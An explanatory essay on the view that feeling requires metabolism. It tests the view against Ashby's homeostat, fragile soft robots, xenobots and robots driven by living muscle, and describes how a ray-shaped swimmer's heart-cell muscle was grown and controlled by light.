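# Living-muscle robots and organisms built from frog cells as tests of the view that feeling requires metabolism

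## The claim that feeling needs a living body, and the machines that test it

The metabolic view of feeling is the position, in philosophy of mind and theoretical biology, that pain, hunger, relief and every other state that feels good or bad depend on a body that must keep making and repairing itself to exist. A thermostat can keep a room warm and a robot can keep its battery charged, but on this view neither has anything of its own to lose, so nothing can feel good or bad to either. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the view its classic form in the middle of the twentieth century. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have since extended, qualified or defended parts of it.

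Over the past two decades, laboratories have built things that are hard to classify as either animals or machines. Biohybrid robots join living tissue, usually muscle, to a synthetic body. Xenobots are small moving bodies made from embryonic cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Both are artificial but partly or wholly alive, so they are natural cases for asking what life contributes to feeling.

### Affect, responsiveness and intelligence

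Affect is feeling that is good or bad for the one who has it. Philosophers call this good or bad quality valence. The pain of a burn has negative valence, and the relief of cold water on the burn has positive valence. Affect belongs to the wider category of consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition, that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Looking at a grey wall is a conscious experience in this sense, though it may be neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

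Responding to the world is different from feeling it. Evan Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, notes that nineteenth-century physiologists could call a surface "sentient" merely because it reacted to a stimulus; he reserves the word for the ability to feel. A swimming bacterium, for example, keeps to a straight line while the nutrient around it grows more concentrated, and when the concentration drops, it tumbles at random until it finds a better direction. Biologists can explain how it reaches food and avoids poisons this way without mentioning pleasure. The bacterium may also enjoy the food, but its swimming does not settle that. Seth avoids the word "sentience" because some writers use it for bare responsiveness and others for experience with valence.

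Seth distinguishes intelligence from feeling by treating it as a matter of what a system can do. He adopts a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A desert ant that learns its way home has some intelligence, and so does a chess program, whether or not it feels anything. Some feelings may require intelligence in practice. Seth observes that regret, for example, plausibly requires a creature to reason about what it might have done instead. But simple pains seem to need very little intelligence, so a machine's skill or a xenobot's lack of intelligence is poor evidence about whether it has affect.

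### Metabolism, homeostasis and stakes

Metabolism is the chemical turnover by which a living thing takes in matter and energy to power, build and repair itself. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps internal variables, such as temperature or energy supply, within limits. Falling blood sugar shows how the two relate to affect. An adult's blood holds about four grams of glucose, the sugar that cells burn for energy, and the brain alone uses about five grams an hour. When the level begins to drop between meals, the pancreas releases less insulin and more glucagon, a hormone that prompts the liver to break down its reserves and pass glucose into the blood. This goes on all night without waking the sleeper. If the level still falls far enough, the person becomes shaky and hungry, looks for food, and feels better after eating. Hunger also has other triggers, such as an empty stomach. In this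 example, burning glucose and using the energy to rebuild tissue is metabolism, holding the glucose level steady is homeostasis, and the unpleasantness of hunger is affect. Defenders of the metabolic view think that hunger feels bad because a body that ran out of fuel would break down.

Jonas worked out the underlying idea during the Second World War in letters to his wife, published as *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944* (Jonas 1944), where he compared a living being with a piece of lifeless matter. Lifeless matter remains the same thing without doing anything. An organism constantly exchanges its matter with its surroundings, and what stays the same is a form that its own activity keeps producing. If it ever merely lasted, as a stone does, it would be dead. Jonas later wrote a sentence that Seth quotes at the head of his own argument: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going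 is its very existence." Such a being has stakes, meaning that its own organization gives it something to lose if its activity fails. Food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever any designer or user might want. On the metabolic view, affect is what this good and bad are like for the organism itself.

The last step of that reasoning is the weakest. Thompson is sympathetic to Jonas but finds no argument in his work that rules out a self-producing organism that responds to what is good or bad for it yet feels nothing.

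The earlier steps mark a real difference between an animal and an ordinary robot. A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low also regulates an internal variable. So did the homeostat, W. Ross Ashby's electromechanical device of the 1940s, which rewired itself until its variables were stable. But a robot left in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year will run again after an hour on the charger, whereas a dog that has starved to death can't be revived by feeding it. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, trace the difference to Immanuel Kant, who held that the parts of an organism exist through and for one another, while an artifact always serves a purpose outside itself. Seth gives the example of a car factory, which produces cars but not itself. Regulation alone is therefore not enough for a metabolic view, and its defenders collectively propose six conditions,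 ranging from turnover of matter to the system somehow registering how well it is doing.

Seth also has his own reason for tying feeling to bodily upkeep, based on predictive processing. On this family of theories, the brain keeps predicting its sensory input and works to reduce the error. Predictions about input from the eyes mostly serve to find out what is there, and visual experience is full of objects laid out in space. Predictions about input from inside the body mostly serve control. The predicted value is a target, and the brain changes the body until it meets that target. Emotions and moods go with this second use, and their most noticeable feature is how good or bad they feel. This match between what the predictions do and how the experience feels is suggestive, but it would not rule out feeling in a robot that controlled its own body by prediction. Seth allows that robots with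 energy needs and breakable parts could have real, non-biological homeostasis.

Seth's argument that feeling needs a living body depends on a further claim, that organisms maintain themselves at every level, down to the single cell. Some of the electrical spikes of neurons, for example, appear to protect the cell against a build-up of damaging chemicals. If signalling and self-maintenance are this entangled, it is hard, though not necessarily impossible, to separate the control process from the living material and run it on something else. Seth grants that his case may be wrong altogether.

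### Biological naturalism, biopsychism and computational functionalism

Biological naturalism, in the sense now common, is the view that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. The philosopher John Searle coined the name for a somewhat different thesis, that conscious states are higher-level properties of processes in the nervous system. Since affect is a form of consciousness, the view implies that affect also requires life. It does not tie feeling to carbon chemistry, and Seth, who defends the view, leaves room for living systems made of something else. He does not explain what separates the conscious living things from the rest.

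Biopsychism is the view that all living systems are conscious or feel. The name comes from the zoologist Ernst Haeckel, who in 1892 placed the view between panpsychism, which holds that all matter has feeling, and zoopsychism, which reserves a mental life in the full sense for the higher animals. Haeckel's scheme suggests that biopsychists also restrict feeling to organisms. Thompson sets that restriction aside because testing it would require settling whether robots could feel, and asks only whether being an organism is enough for feeling. Seth accepts biological naturalism but rejects biopsychism, comparing life without consciousness to wind without a storm.

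Computational functionalism is the view that computations of the right kind are enough for consciousness. "Computation" here is meant in Alan Turing's sense of manipulating symbols by a finite set of rules, which any digital computer with enough storage can do. If the view is true, the material matters only because it has to be able to run the computation, and metabolism is just one way to keep the hardware running. In the best-known related thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a person's brain cells one by one with silicon parts that match each cell's inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems odd to suppose that their experience fades during the operation. Seth describes two replies. Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion, because if consciousness does depend on the material, the operation does affect the person's experience. Peter Godfrey-Smith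 argues that silicon parts could not match living cells so exactly, because metabolism, electric fields and fine timing all affect what a neuron does.

The disagreement is plain in how the two camps treat time. Nathan Gardels, in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, quotes Seth's remark that a million years could pass between two steps of an algorithm without changing the computation. Organisms cannot pause in this way, apart from a few, such as tardigrades, that can dry out and revive. An intermediate position is that consciousness consists in computations that only living material can carry out. Seth calls this computational biological naturalism, a phrase he takes from David Chalmers. If it is correct, both camps are partly right.

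### Two kinds of construct

To build a muscle-driven robot, engineers attach cultured muscle, often grown from mouse or rat cells, to a soft synthetic frame. When the muscle contracts, the frame bends and the device crawls, swims or grips. Skeletal muscle usually needs an outside trigger, such as an electric pulse or a flash of light, while heart muscle beats by itself. The laboratory keeps the cells in a warm nutrient fluid, and they are the only part of the robot with a metabolism.

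A xenobot is a frameless body, about a millimetre across or less, made of frog embryo cells that stick together. It moves by beating tiny hairs on its surface or, in some early designs, by contracting heart muscle. Anthrobots are similar bodies that form themselves from adult human airway cells, and neurobots are xenobots implanted with precursors of nerve cells. The biologist Michael Levin's group has used such bodies to show how far cells can depart from their usual roles. For example, cells that stay put in a person's windpipe become part of an anthrobot that swims. Seth discusses xenobots and anthrobots as part of his evidence on the peculiarities of living material, but adds that they have no direct connection to consciousness so far.

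Both kinds of construct are hard cases because arguments about machines and feeling usually compare a living animal with a lifeless machine. In that comparison, being made by people and being non-living always occur together, and someone who denies that a robot can suffer may be relying on either property. They may think it cannot suffer because its purposes come from a designer rather than from itself, a contrast that Weber and Varela take from Kant, or because it has no metabolism. Both reasons apply to every ordinary robot, so we cannot separate them by considering ordinary robots. We can separate them by considering a xenobot, because people made it and it is alive. Xenobots other than neurobots also lack a nervous system, so they have metabolism without the nervous system that usually accompanies it in the animals we suspect of feeling.

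The separation is not complete. In a footnote, Seth considers whether people have ever designed a self-producing system. He answers that synthetic biology comes closest but arguably falls short, because researchers at best modify cells and have not created them from scratch. People arrange the cells in a xenobot, but the living cells and their evolutionary history come from a frog.

### Is metabolism necessary, and is it sufficient?

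Metabolism is necessary for affect if nothing can feel without it, and sufficient if everything that metabolizes feels. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a candle flame but not sufficient, since an unlit candle can be surrounded by oxygen. Biological naturalists hold that metabolism is necessary (at least if being alive entails metabolizing) but need not hold that it is sufficient. Biopsychists hold that it is sufficient and may leave open whether it is necessary. A strict computational functionalist denies that it is necessary, and can also deny that it is sufficient on the ground that many living things run the wrong computations or none.

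No single construct can answer both questions.

| Suppose that | Is metabolism necessary for affect? | Is metabolism sufficient for affect? |
|---|---|---|
| a xenobot feels | Open; the case is compatible with yes | Open; one case in favour |
| a xenobot feels nothing | Open; the case has no bearing | No |
| a machine without metabolism feels | No | Open; the case has no bearing |
| a machine without metabolism feels nothing | Open; one case in favour | Open; the case has no bearing |

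A xenobot can never refute the claim that feeling requires metabolism, because only a feeling thing without a metabolism could do that. A xenobot that could feel would refute the idea that nothing made by people can feel, but it would not support the view that silicon can. A xenobot that could not feel would count against biopsychism but not against biological naturalism.

Where muscle-driven robots belong in the table depends on whether the muscle's metabolism counts as the robot's own. If it does, the robot belongs in the rows with the xenobot. If it does not, the robot as a whole is a machine without metabolism that contains some living parts. Feeling in such a robot would refute the claim that feeling requires metabolism only if the feeling belonged to the whole device. Feeling that belonged to the strip of muscle would not refute the claim, because the muscle has a metabolism.

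Nobody can yet replace the suppositions in the table with findings because, as Seth points out, there are no reliable tests for consciousness beyond the agreed cases of humans and perhaps some other animals. A frog-cell body without a brain is very different from those cases. Biologists can establish whether a construct turns over its matter, repairs itself and regulates its own state. If a frog-cell body does everything that metabolic views require, anyone who takes metabolism to be sufficient for feeling has to accept that this speck of tissue feels, or else say what it lacks.

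## What metabolic views demand, and why an electronic homeostat fails

W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat in the late 1940s at Barnwood House, the mental hospital outside Gloucester, England, where he was a psychiatrist. Time's *The Thinking Machine* likened the black apparatus to four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each. Ashby told the magazine that calculating machines only take orders, whereas his machine acted on its own and in that sense really thought. He meant it to model how animals adapt to stay alive. Because it adapts without being alive, it is a good test of what metabolic views require beyond self-regulation.

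### How the homeostat works

Ashby began with the fact that only some of an animal's variables matter much to its survival. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one changes little, but a drop in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury soon kills him. Ashby called variables like blood pressure essential variables and defined survival as keeping all of them within limits.

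The corresponding variable in each unit of the homeostat is the magnet's angle from its central position. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the wire's voltage depends on the magnet's angle. An electronic valve turns that voltage into a current roughly proportional to the angle. The current flows through coils in all four units, including the one it came from, and the coils push each magnet one way or the other, so any magnet's movement affects all four.

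*A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, a later adaptation of the design, gives an equation of motion for each unit. For four units it reads:

x_i″ = h(a_i1·x_1 + a_i2·x_2 + a_i3·x_3 + a_i4·x_4) − j·x_i′

Here x_i is the deviation of magnet i, x_i′ its speed and x_i″ its acceleration. The weight a_ik sets how hard and in which direction unit k pushes on unit i. The constant h scales the push, j is the drag, and both can be set to 1. If a single unit feeds only into itself with a weight of −1, a magnet pushed to one side produces a current that pushes it back, and it soon settles at the centre. If the weight is +1, the current pushes the magnet further in the same direction, and a magnet released one degree from the centre passes 45 degrees in less than seven units of time.

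When the magnet reaches about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a stepping switch in the unit moves to its next position. Each of the switch's 25 positions puts a different weight into the circuit. Ashby took the weights from a table of random numbers, so a new setting is no more likely to work than the old one. If the magnet stays beyond the limit, the switch steps again. Once a setting brings the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is. With four switches, the machine has 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations.

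Ashby tested a single unit by reversing one of its connections, which made it unstable. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. He called this ability to find a new stable setting ultrastability, and compared it with an ordinary automatic pilot. If someone connected an autopilot to a plane's ailerons the wrong way round, it would keep making every small roll worse. A homeostat in its place would do the same only until a magnet crossed its limit and the settings began to change.

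Another of Ashby's experiments looks very much like learning from pain. He connected three units and acted as their trainer. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second moved the same way, he punished the system by forcing the third past its 45-degree limit. After two punishments the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it kept doing so in later trials. Ashby explained a rat's behaviour in much the same terms. The rat stood on an electrified grill and thrashed about until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the shocks. After about ten trials it went straight to the pedal. The shocks presumably hurt the rat, but hardly anyone would suppose that forcing a magnet past 45 degrees hurts the homeostat. A metabolic view has to explain the difference.

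### What the homeostat has to lose

Jonas had machines like this in mind when he remarked that the organism has to keep going. The remark comes from his critique of cybernetics, the science of control and feedback to which Ashby's work belonged. He wrote that a feedback mechanism may be running or at rest, and that it exists in either state. When the homeostat is switched off, its magnets hang still, but all its parts remain. Even if the magnets ran away and no setting could stop them, they would reach the end of their travel and the machine would still be intact.

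The homeostat's 45-degree limit therefore differs from the limits on an animal's essential variables. A blood pressure of 30 is dangerous because it kills. Ashby reasoned that an animal must start correcting an essential variable before it reaches a fatal value, and the homeostat's relay imitates that early trigger. But the homeostat has no fatal value beyond 45 degrees. Ashby could have set the relay at 30 or 60 degrees without changing how safe the machine was.

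The metabolic theorist can grant the objection that evolution set the animal's limits much as Ashby set the homeostat's, because the important difference is in what happens when each system crosses its limit, however that limit was set. If engineers altered a bacterium so that it tolerated only half as much salt, they would have chosen its limit, but too much salt would still kill it.

Tardigrades raise a harder problem for the charge that the homeostat has no stakes. A dried tardigrade has almost no chemical activity, yet it can last for years and revive in water, much as a stored machine can be switched on again. If surviving inactivity were enough to show that a thing has no stakes, tardigrades would have none even when active. So the charge against the homeostat should concern what happens while it runs. An active tardigrade uses its food to rebuild its own tissue, whereas a running homeostat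 only wears out, and a technician has to replace its valves when they burn out.

### Regulating a variable and producing a component

The homeostat keeps the angle of a magnet between −45 and +45 degrees. This requirement applies only to the angle, not to the coils, valves and relays that control it. The equation of motion includes these parts only as constants, which stay constant as long as somebody keeps the machine in repair.

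In a living cell the parts themselves are variables. Let c be the number of copies of some component, such as an enzyme. Then

dc/dt = P(c) − kc

where P(c) is the rate at which the cell makes new copies and k is the rate at which existing copies break down. Production depends on c because the cell needs its own components to make more of them. If production stops, c falls exponentially towards zero, and its half-life is ln 2 divided by k.

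A hypothetical enzyme with a half-life of ten hours has a decay constant k of about 0.0693 per hour. A cell with a million copies must make about 69,300 more each hour, or 19 a second, to keep that number steady. If production stops, 500,000 copies remain after ten hours, 250,000 after twenty and fewer than 1,000 after a hundred. A coil in the homeostat has a production rate P of zero whether the machine is on or off, and it lasts only because its k is tiny.

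The way production depends on c can also create a limit. Suppose that

P(c) = V·c² / (K² + c²)

with V about 86,600 copies an hour and K equal to 500,000 copies. Biologists often use this form for molecules that promote their own production. Production now balances breakdown at a million copies, and also at 250,000. Between those numbers the cell makes copies faster than it loses them, so a cell that has lost some recovers. Below 250,000 it loses them faster than it makes them.

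If a poison blocks production for ten hours, the count falls to 500,000, and it climbs back once the poison is gone. If the block lasts thirty hours, the count falls to 125,000. Production then resumes at about 5,100 copies an hour, but the cell loses about 8,700 an hour, so the enzyme disappears even though the poison is gone. The starved dog that food cannot revive is in a similar position. The limit of 250,000 follows from the rates at which the cell makes and loses its parts, not from anyone's choice, and a cell that needs the enzyme dies some time after the count falls below it.

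The equation does not distinguish living things from nonliving ones. A programmer could run it on a laptop, and the laptop would be undamaged when c reached zero. Seth makes the same point about simulation in general, noting that nothing gets wet in a weather-forecasting computer. A candle flame is a stronger counterexample because it is real and sustains itself. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, and if it cools too much, it goes out for good. Most metabolic theorists would still deny that a flame has anything at stake, so they need a criterion beyond production and decay.

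### The six conditions and their authors

Metabolic theorists together supply six conditions for a system with affect: turnover, closure, precariousness, regulation, unity and registration. This list is a synthesis of their work. None of them states it in this form, and some were not writing about feeling.

The demand for material turnover comes mainly from Jonas. An organism lasts only by exchanging its matter, so it always needs more, and Jonas used this need to explain feeling. A plant's roots usually sit in the water and minerals they absorb, but an animal has to cross a distance to reach its food, so Jonas thought it must want food that is still out of reach. He complained that cybernetics described animals as sensors joined to moving parts and left out the emotion that connects the two. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has sensors and a rudder but no need of the ship. Jonas makes it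 plausible that desire would be useful to a moving animal, but he does not show that a creature must have desires to reach something distant, since the torpedo does so without any.

The demand for unity comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the idea of autopoiesis in the early 1970s. Their standard example is a cell. Its membrane keeps molecules close enough together to react, and some of those reactions make the material of the membrane. The cell thus marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, regardless of where an observer would draw the line. The homeostat does not set its own boundary. Ashby could run it with one to four units, and he could count himself as part of the system when he acted as its trainer. Maturana and Varela originally offered autopoiesis as an account without purposes. Varela used it only later, in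 his work with Weber, to explain how things can be good or bad for an organism. Someone can therefore accept their description of the cell and reject everything Jonas says about need.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a theorist of the enactive approach, which treats mind as an activity of living bodies, contributed most to the ideas of precariousness and regulation. He calls a process precarious if it would run down without the network of other processes it belongs to. The enzyme with the ten-hour half-life is precarious, unlike a coil. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo identified a gap in the theory of autopoiesis. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, so self-production alone can't explain how conditions become better or worse for an organism in no immediate danger of dying. He therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to distinguish changes that lead towards the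 limit of survival from changes that lead away from it, and to counteract the dangerous ones in time. A bacterium is adaptive if it turns back from a weak concentration of poison, but not if it simply happens to survive the poison. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) find the common label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading because the main ideas of enactivism now extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it.

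Closure was already part of autopoiesis, but Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio defined it more exactly in *Biological Autonomy* (2015). They call something a constraint if it channels a process without being used up by it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. It breaks down later, so other constraints in the cell have to replace it, and those need replacing too. The system has closure if each of these constraints depends on others in the system and also helps to maintain others. The candle flame lacks closure because it has no separate parts that maintain one another. The homeostat lacks it too. *A Mobile Homeostat*, drawing on the philosopher Margaret Boden, describes a random reset as effectively turning the homeostat into a new machine, but the reset changes the wiring only by choosing among components that Ashby had already put in the box.

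Registration is the condition most directly connected with feeling. It requires that the system's success or failure at keeping itself going make some difference to the system as a whole. The other five conditions are not enough, since a person under deep anaesthesia meets them and apparently feels nothing. Jonas pointed to emotion as a form of registration. Nick Lane, a biochemist, proposes that the voltage across its membrane gives even a bacterium a reading of its own condition. Seth offers the fullest account of how such a reading might become an experience.

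### Seth's route from regulation to feeling

Seth connects bodily control with feeling through the brain's predictions about its own body, but he also argues from what an organism must do to stay alive. An organism can survive in only a few of the states its matter could be in. Entropy measures how spread out a system's states are, so an organism has to keep its entropy low. It can't measure its entropy, but according to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, it can do something equivalent.

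The principle relies on surprisal, which is how improbable a sensory signal is for the kind of system that receives it. A fish on a river bank, for example, receives signals that are highly improbable for a fish. Under certain assumptions, average surprisal over a long period equals entropy. Variational free energy is never smaller than surprisal, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprisal low. The system could in principle calculate its free energy from its own signals and its model of what causes them. With some further assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction errors.

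Seth suggests that the chemistry that keeps a cell intact and the predictions that make up a person's experience may both be ways of minimizing free energy. If they are in some sense the same physical process, he argues, perception and emotion arise directly from bodily upkeep. He acknowledges that other scientists dispute what the equivalence means and how far the free energy principle applies.

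Several commentators on Seth's article have identified a gap in the argument. A critical essay, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, reports Leonard Dung's reconstruction, in which only living systems can have a certain feature and consciousness requires that feature. Both premises must be true of the same feature. Prediction fits the first premise poorly, since computers can predict. Self-production (autopoiesis) fits it better, although Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could produce itself. But it is hard to see why consciousness would require self-production. Matthias Michel points out that people digest food, fight infections and regulate their temperature without any experience of doing so, and concludes that there is no reason to link consciousness to autopoiesis.

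Michel's examples show that upkeep is not sufficient for feeling. It could still be necessary, because the person who digests unconsciously is alive, and so is every creature we know to be conscious. But Seth needs a positive reason to think that upkeep is necessary, and the examples weaken the one he gives. If most bodily regulation is unconscious, the match between regulation and emotion holds only for a small part of regulation, and something other than being regulation must distinguish that part.

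Seth's best candidate is integration. He suggests that each conscious experience brings together many signals from the body and the surroundings to guide regulation and action. A thirsty person crossing a busy road combines the dryness of her mouth, the speed of the traffic and the position of the shop, whereas her kidneys can conserve water without any of that. Integration gives the registration condition some content. If registration meant any internal signal about the system's state, the condition would be too easy, because a fuel gauge would meet it. If it meant felt awareness of that state, the condition would assume the affect it was supposed to explain. Integration requires more than a signal and doesn't presuppose feeling, but a robot could integrate signals too, so integration gives no reason of its own for requiring a living body.

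The homeostat's results on all six conditions are as follows.

| Condition | What the system must do | Main authors | The homeostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Take in matter and energy and rebuild itself from them | Jonas | Fails; only electricity passes through it |
| Closure | Produce or maintain the processes that maintain it | Maturana and Varela; Moreno and Mossio | Fails; none of its parts makes or repairs another |
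| Precariousness | Have parts that decay unless its own activity renews them | Di Paolo, following Jonas | Fails; its parts outlast its activity |
| Regulation | Detect and counteract threats to its own survival | Di Paolo | Passes in form only; it corrects an angle on which nothing depends |
| Unity | Mark itself off as a single whole | Maturana and Varela | Fails; its user decides what belongs to it |
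| Registration | Let its own condition, as a whole, guide what it does | Jonas; Seth | Fails, unless four relays count |

Failing the conditions this badly would show that the homeostat feels nothing only if the conditions were necessary for affect. Someone who thinks that feeling is a kind of computation can agree that the homeostat feels nothing and attribute this to its simplicity, since it has only four magnets and a few hundred thousand settings. The homeostat therefore doesn't support a metabolic view over its rivals. It is more useful for illustrating what proponents of the metabolic view mean by having nothing at stake.

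### Which of Seth's scenarios require life

Seth sets out five scenarios for how an artificial system might become conscious. They differ in their assumptions about what consciousness depends on, and only one requires the system to be alive.

| Seth's scenario | What consciousness depends on | Must the system be alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve along for the ride | Computation, which brings consciousness as AI grows more intelligent | No |
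| Theory-based computational | Particular computations that designers must build in | No |
| Substrate-dependent computational | Computations that only certain materials can carry out | Only if those materials must be living |
| Substrate-dependent, weak | Features such as continuous fields and fine timing, which are not computations | Only if nothing else can have those features |
| Substrate-dependent, strong | Intrinsic properties of living material, including metabolism | Yes |

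The substrate-dependent computational scenario includes what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation. An ordinary program can be moved to a new computer when the old one fails, but a mortal computation depends so closely on the physical quirks of one device that it ends when the device does. Seth thinks any computations in the brain are probably mortal, because the error correction that makes a program transferable uses a lot of energy, and brains use very little. But a mortal computation doesn't require a metabolism, since a one-off electronic circuit could carry one out without making or repairing any of its own parts.

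On the weak version of substrate dependence, consciousness depends on a property such as fine timing, which engineers could in principle obtain from another material. Seth is drawn to the strong version, on which consciousness depends on metabolism and only another metabolism could replace it.

The homeostat helps to separate these scenarios because it isn't a digital computer. Its voltages vary continuously and its magnets move in real time, so Seth's objection that an algorithm can pause for a million years between steps does not apply to it. On the weak version, a far more elaborate machine of the same electrical kind might be conscious, but on the strong version it could not be unless it also made its own parts. The six conditions are necessary only on the strong version, or on the forms of the other two substrate-dependent scenarios that restrict the relevant processes to living things.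 Some theories fall outside the list. Integrated information theory, for example, identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure, whatever it is made of, and so gives life no special role.

### Fragile robots without a metabolism

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio think an engineer would have to copy less of a living body than the stricter theorists require. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), they accept that feelings express the state of a living body and help to keep it alive. But they suggest that a machine that regulated its own vulnerable body might acquire something equivalent to feeling, along with motives of its own.

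Most robots have hard bodies to withstand knocks, but Man and Damasio propose robots that can be easily damaged: "we begin the design of these robots by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability" (quoted in Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte 2022, *Mind the matter*). The robot would have a soft body that must stay within a narrow range of states, sensors to track those states, and software that learns how outside events affect them. For example, a soft gripper might have stretch sensors throughout its skin. After being nicked by a sharp edge, the robot could learn to connect the sight of such edges with the strain that followed, and handle broken glass more carefully. Unlike the homeostat's 45-degree limit, the point at which the gripper's skin tears is set by its material, and exceeding it damages the gripper.

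This improves on the homeostat because the robot regulates something that affects whether its body survives, and the signals that guide it come from its whole body. Harrison and colleagues agree with the general direction. They describe life as a form of organization that does not depend on particular materials, and they hold that a non-living system comes closer to cognition the more of that organization it has. On this view, a fragile robot might be partway to cognition. But they mainly discuss cognition, and a robot that came close to it would not necessarily be close to feeling pain.

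A stricter theorist would object that something can be vulnerable without being precarious. A knock can break a wine glass, but in a cupboard it will last for centuries without doing anything. Likewise, the soft gripper's silicone ages slowly, and the robot's activity does nothing to renew it. In the decay equation, the gripper has a greater risk of sudden loss than a steel one, but its P is still zero. Tom Froese, whom Harrison and colleagues also quote, says of the precariousness intrinsic to organisms that it "is the original reason why things matter to that individual being." Seth draws the line in the same place, because the homeostasis he grants to robots would still not be autopoiesis.

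A self-healing skin would answer only part of this objection. Some soft materials close up after a cut, so an engineer could give the gripper a form of repair. But if the healing agent came from a factory and ran out after a few cuts, the robot could not replenish it. To satisfy closure, the robot would have to make the agent itself, along with whatever it used to make the agent, and a robot that could do this would already have most of a metabolism.

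Man and Damasio can reply that the stricter theorists have not shown why any of this matters to feeling. When a person touches a hot pan, her pain depends on nerve signals triggered by the damage within a second or so, while the proteins in her hand are replaced over hours or days. If a robot had the same signals with the same effects on behaviour, a difference in how its skin was maintained over the following week seems a strange reason to deny that it was in pain. The stricter theorist has to say that the slow process makes the fast signal count as bad news for anyone. No measurement of the robot's skin could confirm this claim about what pain is. The question is different for a robot driven by living muscle, because at least one of its parts has a P above zero.

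## Robots driven by living muscle

In *A swimming robot actuated by living muscle tissue*, Herr and Dennis (2004) built an early muscle-driven robot by fitting two whole thigh muscles from frogs to a small swimming frame. An onboard microcontroller timed the electric pulses that made the muscles contract, and the robot could start, stop and turn within a radius of about 40 centimetres. Most later builders have grown their muscle from separate cells, which lets them choose its shape and thickness.

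### Growing a muscle

The best-documented example is a ray-shaped swimmer from Kevin Kit Parker's laboratory at Harvard. Park, Gazzola and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Phototactic guidance of a tissue-engineered soft-robotic ray*. They minced the heart ventricles of two-day-old rats, broke down the tissue with enzymes and separated the muscle cells by filtering.

Loose cells that settle on a bare surface point in all directions and pull against one another. To line them up, the team stamped the ray's silicone body with fibronectin, a protein that cells grip. The stamp left lines 15 to 25 micrometres wide with gaps of 2 to 4 micrometres, and the cells stretched out along the lines. Together, the lines formed a winding track from the front of each fin to the back. The bends of the track were more than 100 micrometres apart, too far for heart cells to bridge. A day after seeding, the team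 added a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein. On the fourth day they peeled the ray off its mould.

In working heart tissue, the cells stay separate but connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, tiny channels that pass electric current, so a signal that starts in one place spreads through the whole sheet. The precursors of skeletal muscle, the kind that moves an animal's limbs, fuse into long fibres with many nuclei. Builders usually mix these precursors into a soft gel between two anchors, and the cells tighten the gel into a strip. According to *Technology Roadmap of Micro/Nanorobots*, heart-cell robots are therefore generally thin films, while skeletal muscle is formed into three-dimensional blocks and strips.

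Skeletal muscle can also come from a line of mouse cells that divides indefinitely, so builders don't have to collect fresh cells from animals each time, as *Synthetic biology as driver for the biologization of materials sciences* notes. Even with a standard cell line, the results vary. In *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024) write that two biohybrid robots made by identical processes may not turn out alike, because no known laws predict how living cells will interact.

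### From a flash of light to a contraction

A resting muscle cell keeps its inside electrically negative relative to the fluid around it. An electric pulse can reduce this difference directly, and light can reduce it if the cell contains channelrhodopsin-2, the protein whose gene the ray's builders added. Blue light opens a channel in the protein, positive ions flow in, and the cell fires an electrical spike called an action potential.

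The spike raises the calcium level inside the cell. In heart muscle, a little calcium enters from outside and triggers a much larger release from a store within the cell. In skeletal muscle, the change in voltage opens the store more directly. The calcium uncovers binding sites on thin protein filaments, and myosin, a motor protein, binds to those sites and pulls the filaments. Myosin uses ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and so do the pumps that return the calcium to its store and let the muscle relax.

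The light therefore sets the timing of a contraction, but the energy comes from glucose. The ray swam in a warm salt solution containing 0.9 grams of glucose per litre, about as much as human blood contains. Unlike a homeostat, which uses no energy when switched off, the ray's cells burn glucose even when no light shines on them, because they have to keep running their ion pumps and replacing their proteins.

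Heart muscle beats without light to trigger it. Left alone, the ray's fins moved without coordination. When Park and colleagues pulsed light at the front of both fins, the movements became coordinated within five strokes, then disorderly again as soon as the light stopped. *Construction of intelligent moving micro/nanomotors and their applications* reports that chicken heart cells seeded on a soft yarn kept beating for seven days without a trigger.

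Even skeletal muscle can twitch without a trigger when it is young and in culture, and engineers have used this. *Bioinspired Intelligent Soft Robotics* describes a swimmer by Maria Guix and colleagues in which the muscle grows around a printed, spring-like skeleton. As the tissue matures, it works against the spring, and this exercise strengthens it.

### Swimmers with heart muscle

The simplest swimmer is a strip of plastic film with heart cells on one side. The film bends when the cells contract and springs back when they relax. *Biohybrid Soft Robots Powered by Myocyte* gives a top speed of 24 millimetres a minute for an early version built by Adam Feinberg and colleagues.

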